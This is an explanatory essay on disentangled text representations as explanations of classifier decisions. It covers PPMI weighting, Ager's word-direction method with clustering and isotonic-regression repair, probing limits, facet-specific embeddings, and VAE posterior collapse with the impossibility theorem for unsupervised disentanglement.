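# Disentangled text representations as explanations of classifier decisions, from document vectors to large language models

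## Text vectors, latent factors and three meanings of explanation

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a text, such as spam or not spam, positive or negative review, or the discussion group a post came from. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. The accurate ones are usually hard to inspect because they work on long lists of numbers, none of which stands for anything a person could name. One solution is to convert those numbers into nameable properties, or factors. For a film described by its reviews, the factors might include how scary and how romantic it is. Researchers call such a representation disentangled. If a classifier works from it, people can in principle follow the classifier's decisions in terms of those factors.

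Ager (2021) worked through one version of this idea in a Cardiff University doctoral thesis, *Disentangling Low-Dimensional Vector Space Representations of Text Documents*. Ager looked for factors in ordinary document vectors (lists of usually 50 to a few thousand numbers, each list representing a whole text) and built very small classifiers on the result. Near the end of the thesis, Ager asks whether the same approach would work on BERT, a neural language model that Google released in 2018.

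### From word counts to document vectors

The simplest way to turn a document into numbers is to count its words. In a bag-of-words representation, each document is a row, each word in the vocabulary is a column, and each cell holds the number of times that word occurs in that document. This representation ignores word order, and its rows are very long and mostly zeros. After cleaning, Ager's copy of 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from 1990s online discussion groups, had 18,302 documents and 51,064 distinct words.

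Raw counts give too much weight to words that are common everywhere. In a set of film reviews "movie" may be the most frequent word in a document and still reveal nothing about the film. Positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI) corrects for this by comparing how often a word occurs in a document with how often it would occur there by chance:

PPMI(d, w) = max( 0, log₂ [ P(w, d) / ( P(w) · P(d) ) ] )

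P(w, d) is the share of all word occurrences in the collection that are word w in document d, P(w) is the share that are word w in any document, and P(d) is the share that fall in document d. Suppose a collection has a million words and one review has 200. If "movie" occurs 10,000 times overall, we would expect two of those occurrences in the review by chance. If the review has exactly two, the fraction is 1 and the weight, which is its logarithm, is 0. If "gore" occurs 100 times overall and four of those are in the review, the fraction is 200 and the weight is about 7.6.

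The formula sets negative values to zero. According to the appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), these values are unreliable because it takes an enormous amount of text to show that two things occur together less often than chance. The appendix also describes a bias towards rare words. In the example above, a misspelling whose only occurrence in the million words is in this review would get a weight of about 12.3 and outrank "gore". Ager dropped every word that occurred in only one document, which removes the worst of these cases.

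After weighting, each column is still labelled with a word, so a person can read it, but one word covers very little. Ager gives the example of a classifier limited to a single test for deciding whether a post is about cars. Testing for the word "automobile" finds some of the right posts but misses those that mention diesel engines or Volkswagens without using it. Denser vectors avoid this problem because they place documents with similar content close together even when the exact words differ. Ager used several methods to make them.

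Principal component analysis (PCA) represents the documents on new axes, each a weighted sum of the word columns. The first axis is the one along which the documents vary most, and each later axis captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Keeping 100 axes reduces each document from 51,064 numbers to 100.

Multi-dimensional scaling (MDS) starts from a table of the dissimilarity between every pair of documents. Ager measured this by the angle between the two PPMI vectors, rescaled so that 0 means the vectors point the same way and 1 means the documents share no weighted words. MDS then places the documents as points in a space with a chosen number of dimensions, so that the distances between points match the table as closely as possible. The table grows with the square of the number of documents, so a set of 50,000 film reviews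 was too large for MDS.

Doc2Vec, which Le and Mikolov (2014) introduced in *Distributed Representations of Sentences and Documents*, learns its vectors by prediction instead. Each document starts with its own random vector. A small network combines this vector with those of several neighbouring words from the document to predict the next word, and training adjusts all the vectors to improve the predictions. For a new document, only that document's vector is adjusted. The textbook *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) also covers a simpler version, which predicts the words from the document vector alone. Doc2Vec needs running text, which Ager did not have for two of the five datasets.

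The crudest method is to average the pretrained vectors of a document's words. These vectors are trained on a large text collection, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. Ager averaged the vectors of words that occurred at least twice and was somewhat surprised to find that this unweighted average did better than one weighted by frequency or PPMI.

### Why a single coordinate means nothing

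All of these methods care about where documents lie relative to one another, and that leaves the individual coordinates without a meaning of their own. Four invented films show why. Score each from 0 to 2 on how scary and how romantic it is, then turn the whole picture by 45 degrees:

| Film | Scary | Romantic | Coordinate 1 after turning | Coordinate 2 after turning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
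| Slasher | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| Love story | 0 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Gothic romance | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 0 |
| Nature documentary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Turning the coordinates leaves every distance between films unchanged, so a method that only fits distances cannot distinguish the two versions. PCA cannot either, since these four films vary equally in every direction. But the turned coordinates are useless to a reader, because no cut-off on either one separates the scary films from the rest. Coordinate 1 gives the slasher and the love story the same value, and coordinate 2 gives the gothic romance and the documentary the same value. *Mathematical Aspects of Word Embeddings* (Carrington, 2021) treats the corresponding problem for word vectors under its statistical name, non-identifiability.

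Subtracting coordinate 2 from coordinate 1 and dividing by 1.41 still recovers the original scariness scores. Scariness is now a direction at an angle to the axes. Ager's method, which builds on earlier work by Joaquín Derrac and Steven Schockaert, looks for such directions by finding words whose presence or absence in a text can be predicted with a straight cut through the space.

In a disentangled representation, each component tracks one factor, and only a few components track the same factor. Ager's definition requires components to correspond to "semantically meaningful (i.e. predictive)" properties. Equating meaningful with predictive is convenient because predictive power is easy to measure, but a component can predict a label well and still be hard for people to understand. Ager acknowledged that the thesis had not tested with people how interpretable the feature labels were.

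Some compact representations are readable from the start. A topic model such as latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) assumes that every document is a mixture of topics and that every topic is a set of probabilities over words. One topic might give high probability to "court", "trial" and "lawyer". LDA infers both the topics and each document's topic proportions from the documents alone. It then represents a document as a short list of proportions, such as 70% of one topic and 30% of another. People usually label a topic with its most probable words. LDA is therefore a natural baseline for methods that extract factors from dense vectors, and Ager used it as one.

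### Classifiers and hidden states

A classifier maps each document's vector to a label. A linear classifier multiplies each component by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. A decision tree compares one component at a time with a set value, and each result leads to another comparison or to a label. A neural network passes the vector through a series of layers, each of which computes a new vector from the last one using weighted sums and a simple non-linear function. The vectors at the intermediate layers are its hidden states. Training changes each document's hidden states until the final layer can separate the classes, so a hidden state can also serve as a document vector, which is how Ager used it.

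Most current language models are transformers, which produce many hidden states per text. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. Every layer then uses attention to update each token's vector with information from other tokens. After a few layers, the vector for "bank" in a sentence about rivers differs from the one in a sentence about loans. The chapter *Masked Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the original BERT as having 12 layers, 768 numbers per token in each layer, up to 512 tokens and about 100 million parameters (trained numbers). A 512-token text therefore produces about 4.7 million hidden-state numbers, whereas Doc2Vec would produce a few hundred.

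BERT is trained to fill in a small share of tokens that have been blanked out, using the words on both sides. To turn it into a classifier, engineers add an output layer, which takes as input the top-layer vector of a special marker that BERT places before every text. This vector comes to carry information about the whole text. The output layer multiplies the vector's 768 numbers by a set of weights and converts the results into one probability per label. Further training on labelled examples fits the new layer and usually adjusts the rest of the network as well.

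The large language models behind chat assistants read from left to right and predict the next token. They can classify text without an added layer. A user can prompt the model with a review and ask whether it is positive or negative, and the model answers with whichever continuation it assigns the higher probability. Jurafsky and Martin explain in *Introduction* (2026) that this works because answers are likely to follow questions in the model's training text, and because developers train the model further on many instructions and their responses. These models also have hidden states and compute the probabilities from the top one, but someone who can use the model only through a company's service normally sees the answer and not the vectors.

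### Readable classifiers, proxy models and internal accounts

People use the word "explanation" for different things in this field, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

A classifier can serve as its own explanation if it is simple enough to read. Ager's standard case is a shallow decision tree, limited to one, two or three tests per document. In a tree that identifies sports films, the first test uses a factor labelled "coach, sports, team, sport, football". Because the tree itself makes the decision, the explanation always matches it. The tree can still include tests that make no sense for the category, such as a lower one for "virus", which Ager attributed to overfitting, probably on a single film about a virus.

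A proxy model is a simple model fitted to the outputs of a complex one. The complex model still makes the decisions, and the proxy approximates them in a readable form. Ager proposed judging a neural network's proxy by its fidelity, meaning how well its predictions match the network's. A proxy with high fidelity may still reach its answers in a different way, as an example that the thesis uses for another purpose shows. Suppose most of the people who post about Microsoft Windows in the training data sign off with a Canadian email address. A network might learn to look for ".ca". A proxy tree that tests for Windows vocabulary would agree with the network on nearly every post of that kind, but would give a plausible and false picture of what the network does.

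Finding that out requires an account of what the network used to produce its output. Such an account is a causal claim that the label would have changed if the address had been different. To test the claim, one has to change or remove the factor and see whether the label changes, because agreement between outputs cannot establish it.

### Present in the vector, unused in the decision

The usual way to look for the factor in a network's hidden states is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the network's vectors. If the probe succeeds, the property is present in the vectors, but the network may not use it, as Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020).

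They used a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only the 69,652 training pairs from a large set in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varies in these pairs, so it cannot help a model do the task. They trained several small networks on these pairs and, for comparison, trained the same networks on an ordinary sample of equal size. Then they froze the networks and trained probes to tell past from present tense in new sentences.

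Probes on the ordinary networks identified tense with 80.4% to 82.9% accuracy, and probes on the networks whose task did not require tense did almost as well, at 78.4% to 82.8%. Guessing would have scored 50%. Much of the tense information seems to have come from the word vectors, which others had already trained on a different task. When Ravichander and colleagues started ordinary networks from random word vectors instead, the probes' accuracy on tense fell to between 60% and 63%.

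The experiment tested no transformers, and its automatic rule for sorting sentences by tense agreed with the benchmark's own labels only about 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences were probably included by mistake. I do not think either limitation makes the shortcut valid, because the comparison only has to show that a probe can score well on a property that the task gives the network no reason to use.

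Elazar and colleagues (2021) later tested a property's role directly by removing it from the vectors and observing the output. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), they found no correlation between how well a probe can detect a property and how much the task depends on it.

A successful probe may also have detected something other than what its builders intended. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes that were meant to detect whether a statement is true but instead detected a feature that correlated with truth in the training examples. Failure is more informative, because if every probe anyone tries fails, the network probably lacks the information and therefore cannot use it.

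### The question about BERT

Ager had already applied the method to the hidden layers of small networks. For networks trained to classify, decision trees of at most three questions built on the extracted factors were nearly as accurate as the networks in most cases, and more accurate in one. The thesis then examines whether BERT's hidden layers can be disentangled into interpretable features, and whether an interpretable classifier can be learned from them.

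BERT makes both parts harder. It has a vector for every token at every layer, so someone must first decide which of them represents the document. A shallow tree built on BERT's factors would be a readable alternative to BERT if it were trained on the true labels, and a proxy for BERT if it were trained on BERT's predictions. Even with a good answer to both parts, neither tree would establish that BERT relied on those factors when it classified a text.

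## Finding meaningful directions in document vectors

Scariness was easy to recover in the four-film example because we started with the films' scariness scores. A real collection of reviews has no such scores, and no list of factors to score. Derrac and Schockaert (2015), in *Inducing semantic relations from conceptual spaces*, avoided both problems by using words already in the texts.

Derrac and Schockaert were mainly interested in reasoning. Someone who knows that British shops can't legally sell beer to a 17-year-old can guess that they can't sell whiskey either, because whiskey is stronger. A program can make that inference only if it has drinks ordered by strength, and large public databases of facts mostly lack such orderings. Some recommender systems could already handle a request for "a film like this one, but grittier", but they relied on supervised training. Derrac and Schockaert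 wanted to learn orderings, such as "more fruity than" for wines, from unlabelled text. They worked on wines, films and types of place, and used MDS to turn each collection into vectors. The place-type data that Cardiff University published with the paper come in versions with 20, 50, 100 and 200 dimensions.

In *Modelling Salient Features as Directions in Fine-Tuned Semantic Spaces*, Ager, Kuželka and Schockaert (2018) added a way to correct the positions of misranked documents. Ager then tested the procedure on five collections and four kinds of document vector.

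### From a word to a ranking

The procedure uses a vector v_d for each document d and the documents' word counts. It starts with a list of candidate words. Ager took the 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 most frequent words, whichever worked best, while the 2018 paper used only nouns and adjectives above a frequency threshold.

For each candidate word w, every document gets the label 1 if it contains w and 0 if it does not. A linear classifier then learns to predict this label from the document's vector, v_d. It finds a vector D_w and a number b such that D_w · v_d + b is positive, as far as possible, for the documents that contain the word and negative for the others. Most words are missing from most documents, so Ager gave the documents that contain the word a higher weight in training, n / 2y, where n is the number of documents and y the number that contain the word. If 100 documents out of 10,000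 contain "scary", each of them gets a weight of 50, and the two groups have equal influence. Ager got similar results with two standard linear classifiers, a support vector machine and logistic regression.

The points where D_w · v_d + b equals zero form a flat boundary through the space, and D_w is perpendicular to it. This perpendicular vector is the feature direction. Documents are then ranked by

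r(w, d) = D_w · v_d

We can ignore the constant b, which adds the same amount to every document's score, and the length of D_w, because neither changes the order of the documents.

The classifier was trained only to predict whether a word was present. The method assumes that the classifier's output also measures degree, so that a film far beyond the boundary is scarier than one just past it. The method's usefulness depends on this assumption. An advantage of ranking films this way is that a film can rank low for a word that its reviews use only incidentally. Ager imagines a review that contains "scary" only in a complaint about how much studios spend on advertising. The film's vector probably lies among those of films that are not scary, so it ranks low.

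### Which words to keep

This produces thousands of directions, most of no interest. Derrac and Schockaert kept only the words whose presence the classifier predicted well. MDS places documents according to their similarity, so a property that affects many of those similarities should also affect where the documents are placed, and a hyperplane should separate the documents that have it from the rest. Ager expected the same of the other kinds of document vector.

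It is less obvious how to measure "predicted well". Suppose again that 100 documents out of 10,000 contain the word. A classifier that always answers "absent" has an accuracy of 99%. One that finds 80 of the 100 documents, and wrongly flags 320 others, has an accuracy of only 96.6%, although it has learned something and the other has not. Two common measures correct for this:

- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (here 80 of 400 flagged documents, or 0.2) and recall (80 of 100, or 0.8). The useful classifier gets 0.32 and the useless one 0.
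- Cohen's kappa is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the accuracy and p_e is the accuracy to expect from chance, given how often the classifier says "present". The useful classifier gets 0.31 and the useless one 0.

Derrac and Schockaert used kappa. Ager and colleagues found that it was sometimes too strict and that plain accuracy could give better results. They also introduced a measure that ignores the boundary and judges the ranking itself. Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which comes from research on search engines, compares the ranking with the word's PPMI weight in each document:

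DCG = Σ_i PPMI_i / log₂(i + 1), and NDCG = DCG / (the highest DCG that any ordering could reach)

PPMI_i is the word's weight in the document at position i. Because of the logarithm, mistakes near the top cost more. Take three documents with weights 3, 1 and 0. The ideal order has a DCG of 3.63. Swapping the top two lowers NDCG to 0.80, whereas swapping the bottom two lowers it only to 0.96. Ager also tried Spearman's rank correlation, which treats all positions alike, and found it unsuitable because a word's PPMI weight is the same in a great many low-ranked documents. (The formula printed in the thesis uses 2^PPMI − 1 in the ideal sum but plain PPMI in the other. Under that version even a perfect ranking would usually not score 1, so anyone repeating the work should use the same gain in both.)

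Ager compared the words that each rule selected from one MDS space of films:

| Scoring rule | What it rewards | Examples of words that only this rule selected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Correct answers, including easy "absent" ones | bags, summers, woefully |
| F1 | Finding the word's documents without too many false alarms | company, post, impression |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance | flawless, garbage, guns, featurette, reviewed |
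| NDCG | A ranking that matches PPMI, above all at the top | satire, marry, sexuality |

All four rules selected "horror", "laughs" and "thriller". In Ager's reading, accuracy and F1 also selected words that are hard to interpret as properties of a film, kappa added words of praise and abuse and stray text from review sites, and NDCG found the largest number of useful properties. NDCG also gave the best classifiers in most of the thesis's tests. But this is one person's reading of word lists from one collection, and the earlier paper by Ager and colleagues is more cautious. They had expected accuracy and kappa to favour yes-or-no properties and NDCG to favour properties that vary by degree, but found no such pattern. Tests on held-out data led them to choose accuracy for newsgroup posts, NDCG for films and kappa for place types.

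None of these rules can distinguish a topic from an accident of the text. In 20 Newsgroups, the words that scored highly in both the MDS and the Doc2Vec spaces include "skepticism", "chastity", "intellect", "shameful" and "surrender", along with what look like a radio call sign and an email address without its punctuation. These appear to come from a single poster's signature, which included a quip about scepticism being the chastity of the intellect. Ager had used a tool that strips headers, footers and quotations from the posts, but it evidently did not remove this signature. The words pass the test because they occur together and a hyperplane can separate the posts that contain them. Ager worried that a model might rely on a quirk of the people posting, such as their Canadian email addresses, and this worry applies to the features as much as to the classifier built on them.

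The selected words also depend on what counts as a document. In the film collection, each document combines all the reviews of one film, and the top words include "horror", "hilarious" and "bollywood". In a collection where each document is a single review, the top words are mostly names, such as "norris", "holmes" and "streisand". The choice of document vectors also affects which words score highly. For newsgroup posts, MDS gave high scores to conversational words such as "hi" and "sorry", while Doc2Vec gave them to "cryptology" and "diesel". For films, PCA gave high scores to "copyright" and "compuserve", which come from the review sites' boilerplate.

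### What clustering gains and loses

Single words make poor labels. In a film review, the closest neighbours of "numbers" are "singing", "songs" and "broadway", which make clear that it refers to music, whereas the word alone might suggest mathematics. Some words, such as "funny" and "hilarious", are also too similar to be useful as separate features. So the last step groups similar directions and replaces each group with its average, after scaling every direction to the same length. The words in each group become its label.

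Derrac and Schockaert choose the centres of the groups one at a time, starting with the best-scoring word. Each further centre is the candidate least similar to the centres already chosen, measured by its highest cosine with any of them. Every remaining word then joins its nearest centre. This method spreads the centres out, but it never revises a poor early choice, and it assigns every candidate to a group, even if the candidate fits none of them well. Ager compared it with K-means, a standard algorithm that starts from randomly chosen centres, assigns each direction to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps.

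Whether K-means or Derrac and Schockaert's clustering method works better seems to depend on which factor someone needs. K-means produced a group of "franchise", "sequels", "sequel" and "installments". Derrac and Schockaert's method also included "entry" and "returns" in that group, which pulled the direction away from sequels. But their method put soldiers and guns in one group, while K-means separated them, and the combined group was better at identifying films with the plot keyword "machine-gun". Ager and colleagues found Derrac and Schockaert's method slightly better than K-means in 2018, but in the thesis K-means did better in many cases.

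Averaging helps when several words describe the same thing. Some reviewers write "bloody" and others "gory", and the average of the two directions should track the amount of blood in a film better than either direction alone. Clustering can also produce a factor that no single word names. For example, "gripping" grouped with "emotional", "families" and "complex" describes a family drama.

Grouping words does harm when one of them has more than one use. Ager's example is "cute", which reviewers apply to romances and also to films about animals. Suppose "cute" joins a group with "romance" and "love". In invented numbers, let the first axis measure romance and the second cute animals, with "romance" and "love" both pointing along (1, 0) and "cute" along (0.6, 0.8). Their average is (0.87, 0.27). A mildly romantic film at (0.5, 0) scores 0.43 on this average, while a film about puppies at (0,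 3), with no romance, scores 0.80. On "romance" alone they would have scored 0.5 and 0. Adding "cute" makes the group worse at finding romances, and the group is still poor at finding films about animals, so "cute" would work better in a group of its own. Readers can't see this problem from the label, because "romance, love, cute" looks like a sensible description of a romantic film.

### Why "fence" ranked first for death

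Some bad rankings have causes other than the choice of words. The place-types collection has 1,383 documents, each named after a tag on the photo-sharing site Flickr, such as "mountain" or "fence". Its text consists of the tags that users put on photos with that tag. Ager and colleagues list the three highest-ranked places for ten features, and "fence" is among them for six. It ranks first for {dead, hole, death} and {amazing, dream, awesome}, and second for {spooky, creepy, scary}.

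They attribute this to a conflict between representing similarity and ranking documents. A space built for similarity has to put an unusual document far from all the others, which is also where the extremes of each ranking are. They illustrate this with a space of grey circles and squares that also contains one red triangle. Because the triangle is placed far from the other shapes, it comes out as both the lightest and the squarest.

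The arithmetic makes this hard to avoid. D_w · v_d equals the length of D_w times the length of v_d times the cosine of the angle between them, so a long enough vector can win with a poor angle. Take the direction D = (0.6, 0.8) and four documents:

| Document | Vector | Score D · v | Cosine with D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (3, 1) | 2.6 | 0.82 |
| B | (1, 2) | 2.2 | 0.98 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.80 |
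| X | (5, 0) | 3.0 | 0.60 |

X has the highest score of the four despite having the worst angle. Ranking by angle alone would put X last, but it would not fix a related problem. For {steep, climb, slope}, the top three places were "mountain", "landscape" and "national park". Landscapes and national parks are not especially steep. They rank high because the space encodes similarity, and they are similar to "mountain".

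### Repairing the space with word counts

The geometry can be checked against the word counts. Ager describes a Bollywood film whose few reviews used only vocabulary specific to Indian cinema. The film ranked near the top for a variety of features even though the corresponding words never appeared in its reviews. The repair moves documents like this one so that the rankings agree better with the counts.

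It begins by computing PPMI for whole clusters. The count of a cluster in a document is the sum of the counts of its words, and the formula is otherwise the same as for single words. This is more reliable than using one word. The word "violent" may never appear in reviews of a violent film, but "bloody" or "brutal" probably will, and reviews of a film that only contains "violent language" will not include many of the other words. Ranking the documents by the cluster's PPMI values gives a target order.

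An order is not yet something that a network can learn from directly. Finding a space that reproduces a whole set of rankings exactly is computationally very hard, so Ager and colleagues settle for target scores. They could have used the PPMI values themselves, but these differ so much from the existing scores that fitting them would destroy most of the similarity structure. Instead they look for the smallest change that respects the target order. If τ_i is the new target for document i, they minimise

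Σ_i (τ_i − D · v_i)², subject to τ never decreasing as PPMI increases

This is isotonic regression. Suppose that PPMI orders the four documents in the table X, C, B, A, from lowest to highest. Their current scores in that order are 3.0, 0.8, 2.2 and 2.6, which decrease only from X to C. The smallest correction is to give X and C their average, 1.9. The sequence is then 1.9, 1.9, 2.2, 2.6, which never decreases, so B and A keep their scores. X has gone from the highest score to the joint lowest.

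This raised C's score from 0.8 to 1.9, although nothing was wrong with its original score. A more extreme outlier would do more damage. If X were at (15, 0), it would score 9, and its average with C would be 4.9. That is above B's score, so B would have to be included, which lowers the average to 4.0. This is still above A's score, and including A gives all four documents a target of 3.65, so the ranking would be lost. In a collection of thousands, the excess is spread over many more documents, so one outlier should matter much less, but the example shows that the method's "smallest change" can be divided rather unfairly among documents.

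The last step is a small neural network that moves the documents towards their targets. It computes a new vector for each document and then a score for each cluster:

h_i = tanh(W v_i + b), and g_i = D′ h_i

W and b are learned numbers, and tanh keeps each component between −1 and 1. D′ is a learned table with one row per cluster. Training reduces the squared difference between the scores g_i and the targets, summed over all documents and clusters. After training, h_i is the document's new vector, and the rows of D′ are the new feature directions. The targets come from the word counts, so nobody has to label anything. Because all the clusters share the same h_i, adjusting it for one cluster can worsen the fit for another. Ager gives the example of "berardin", a piece of metadata from the reviews. Fitting a ranking for it would be unlikely to improve any other direction, whereas fitting "horror"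 and "funny" together would probably improve both.

The rankings do change a good deal:

| Feature | Top three places before | Top three places after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| dead, hole, death | fence, steps, park | grave, cemetery, graveyard |
| amazing, dream, awesome | fence, building, beach | hotel pool, resort, beach resort |
| spooky, creepy, scary | hallway, fence, building | hospital room, hospital ward, patient room |
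| steep, climb, slope | mountain, landscape, national park | ski slope, steep slope, slope |

"Fence" has gone from all ten lists, and the graves and resorts are clear improvements. The last row is less convincing. Its top three are now all places with "slope" in their names, and the repair removed "mountain", which Ager and colleagues had called clearly relevant to steepness. A network trained to agree with word counts tends to retrieve documents that use the words, which loses some of the advantage of using vectors. Better agreement with PPMI after the repair is therefore not evidence that the factors are better. Shallow decision trees are a more independent test, and the repair usually improved them, but not for the sentiment of film reviews.

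### What the procedure takes for granted

The procedure can only find factors that correspond to a word. Clustering relaxes this a little, as the family dramas showed, but each group still starts from words in the documents. If reviewers respond to a film's slow pacing without mentioning it, no candidate word will identify that factor. The method also counts "not scary at all" as an occurrence of "scary", so it relies on such cases being rare or on the rest of the text outweighing them. *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings* (2025) addresses a similar problem. Most perceptual features, such as the sweetness of a food, have no ready examples for training a linear classifier, so its method compares a language model's vector for the food with the model's vector for a description of the feature.

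The method also finds only properties that a straight cut can separate. In the four-film example, suppose critics used some word for the slasher and the love story but not for the gothic romance or the documentary, perhaps because it means sticking to one genre. No straight line separates those two pairs, so the method would discard the word however important it was. The same goes for a property in the middle of a scale, such as lukewarm reviews between glowing and hostile ones. Straight directions do seem to capture a lot, and researchers have since found many inside large language models. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that these are often not at right angles to each other, so a change along one also changes others. The word-direction method doesn't prevent this either. Derrac and Schockaert's clustering starts from centres as close to right angles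 as it can find, but the averaged directions can still overlap.

Finally, the documents should all come from one domain. Films can be ranked from least to most scary, but it would make little sense to include recipes and tax forms in the same ranking. In a mixed collection, "pitching" would cover both baseball and sales, and the largest differences would be between kinds of document. Both the 2018 paper and the thesis therefore build a separate space for each collection.

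### Separate spaces for separate facets

Even within one domain, things can be alike in some respects and different in others. Another Cardiff thesis, *Learning Facet-Specific Entity Embeddings* (Alshaikh, 2021), calls these respects facets. Two buildings may have the same architectural style but stand in different countries. A single space combines style and location into one distance. Suppose one pair of buildings differs by 0 in style and 5 in location, and another pair by 3 in style and 4 in location. If the two facets lie at right angles, both pairs are 5 apart, so the distance alone doesn't show which pair looks alike.

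Alshaikh addresses this by giving each facet its own small space. This should also partly reduce the problem with outliers. A building in a very odd style would be far from the others in the style space, but it could have ordinary neighbours and an ordinary rank in the location space. Separate spaces would also help with search. Someone who asks for more places like Barcelona, Madrid and Alicante presumably wants other Spanish cities, and a program with several spaces can look for the one where these three are close together.

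The thesis proposes three ways of doing this without labelled data. One keeps the word directions but arranges them in two levels, first finding broad features and then looking for finer ones only among the documents on the positive side of a broad one. In a space of shapes, it would separate polygons from other shapes, then train a second classifier on the polygons alone to find those with four sides. In a collection of organisations, it first picks out the political ones, then those among them whose descriptions call them democratic or left-wing. The finer property therefore doesn't have to be linearly separable across the whole collection, only among the documents where it applies.

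Another approach uses the word directions and pretrained word vectors to sort features into facets, then splits the original space step by step into smaller ones. For buildings, Alshaikh reduces a space of 100 dimensions to facets of 10 dimensions each. The words for one facet include "campuses", "offices", "hotels", "hospitals" and "shops", which suggest what a building is for, but also "area" and "cities", which fit less well. Both approaches rely on the word-direction method and on clustering, so a signature mistaken for a topic, or the word "cute" in the wrong group, can shape a whole facet.

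Alshaikh's third model learns the features that describe each facet and the facet's own vectors at the same time, directly from word counts rather than from an existing vector space. It is a mixture of experts, which combines several small models and learns how much weight to give each. In Alshaikh's experiments, facet-specific vectors improved the prediction of categories and properties.

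## Training a text model to keep factors apart

The word-direction method looks for factors in a space after training. The alternative is to separate the factors during training, by adding terms to the objective that favour keeping different factors in different components. Many attempts start from the variational autoencoder (VAE), and researchers tried most of them on images before text.

### A price on the code

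An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder turns a text x into a short vector z, the code, and the decoder reconstructs the text from the code. In a VAE, the encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. This is usually a Gaussian with a mean μ and a spread σ for each coordinate, and the decoder works from a random draw. Training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − KL( q(z | x), p(z) )

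Here q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution for this text, and p(z) is a fixed prior, usually a set of independent standard Gaussians. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior, and so penalizes encoding information about the text. For one coordinate with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1). A coordinate that stays at μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every text adds no penalty but carries no information. Setting μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 adds a penalty of about 3.8.

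The β-VAE multiplies the VAE's KL-divergence penalty by a number β, which researchers usually set above 1 for images. Because the coordinates of the prior are independent, a larger penalty pushes the codes towards coordinates that don't correlate with one another. Researchers hoped that these coordinates would be the factors.

### Why text decoders often ignore the code

A text decoder usually predicts each word from both z and the preceding words. A strong decoder can predict well from the preceding words alone. The result is posterior collapse, in which the encoder's distribution matches the prior for every text, so z carries no information about the text.

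Zhang, Prokhorov and Shareghi (2021), in *Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement of Text*, give an unusually clear view of it, because they generated their own sentences from known factors. Each sentence in their simpler dataset, YNOC, states that a person had some occupation in some city in some year. Ten years, 40 names, 20 occupations, 30 cities and three sentence templates give 720,000 sentences. They trained small recurrent networks with four-number codes, five times per method:

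| Model | KL | Reconstruction loss | Sum | Coordinates in use, of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VAE (β = 1) | 0.02 | 13.48 | 13.50 | 0.4 |
| β-VAE, β = 0.8 | 1.39 | 12.14 | 13.53 | 1.0 |
| β-VAE, β = 0.2 | 4.25 | 9.72 | 13.97 | 1.0 |
| MAT-VAE, which favours sparse codes | 15.38 | 7.12 | 22.50 | 3.2 |

The ordinary VAE collapsed because using the code could not lower its total loss. A decoder that has learned the templates and word lists, but has no information about the particular sentence, can do no better than assign equal probability to all 720,000 possible sentences. Its average loss therefore can't be lower than ln 720,000, or 13.49. The loss in the first row is almost exactly that, so the decoder had learned the dataset perfectly without the code. At β = 1, each unit of information in the code adds at least as much to the total loss as it removes from the reconstruction loss.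 At β = 0.2, the same unit adds only a fifth as much. The total loss is then 9.72 + 0.2 × 4.25 = 10.57, well below 13.49, so the model uses its code.

Text models therefore often need β below 1, which weakens the pressure meant to separate the factors. The β-VAEs in the table did not collapse, but they used about one coordinate for four factors.

### The impossibility theorem

Even when a model uses all its coordinates, the data alone cannot determine which coordinates are the right ones. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, considered any two or more independent factors z with a probability density. They proved that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although every component of f(z) depends on every component of z almost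 everywhere. No one can tell from the data whether z or f(z) produced it, and a representation that is disentangled with respect to one is entangled with respect to the other.

The scary and romantic films show how this works. Suppose that scariness S and romance R are independent across a large collection and that each follows a standard Gaussian. Turning the axes by 45 degrees, as before, gives

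a = (S + R) / √2 and b = (R − S) / √2

Both a and b have variance 1. Their covariance is (Var R − Var S) / 2 = 0, and for jointly Gaussian variables this makes them independent. So a and b are two independent standard Gaussians, just like S and R. For any decoder that writes reviews from S and R, there is another that takes a and b, converts them back to S and R, and writes the same reviews with the same probabilities. More reviews therefore won't help distinguish the two decoders.

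Gaussians are a special case because a plain rotation leaves them unchanged. If S and R were uniform, their joint distribution would be a square, and rotating it would give a diamond, in which an extreme value of a forces b towards zero. That dependence would reveal the rotation. Linear independent component analysis can use such dependence to recover the factors if the data are weighted sums of independent factors, at most one of them Gaussian. But a neural decoder can also apply nonlinear functions, so it can turn each uniform factor into a Gaussian, rotate the two, and turn the results back into uniform variables, which hides the rotation.

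The theorem concerns arbitrary data and shows that a method needs assumptions about both the model and the data to work. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem does not account for structure in real data, which might lead some models to the right solution.

Extra information can remove the ambiguity:

- **Labels.** If someone scores even a few films for scariness, a is ruled out, because it gives the slasher and the love story the same value.
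- **Pairs.** Suppose we know that two films share one factor but not which one. The slasher and the gothic romance have the same scariness, so they differ in only one of the original coordinates. They differ in both of the turned ones.
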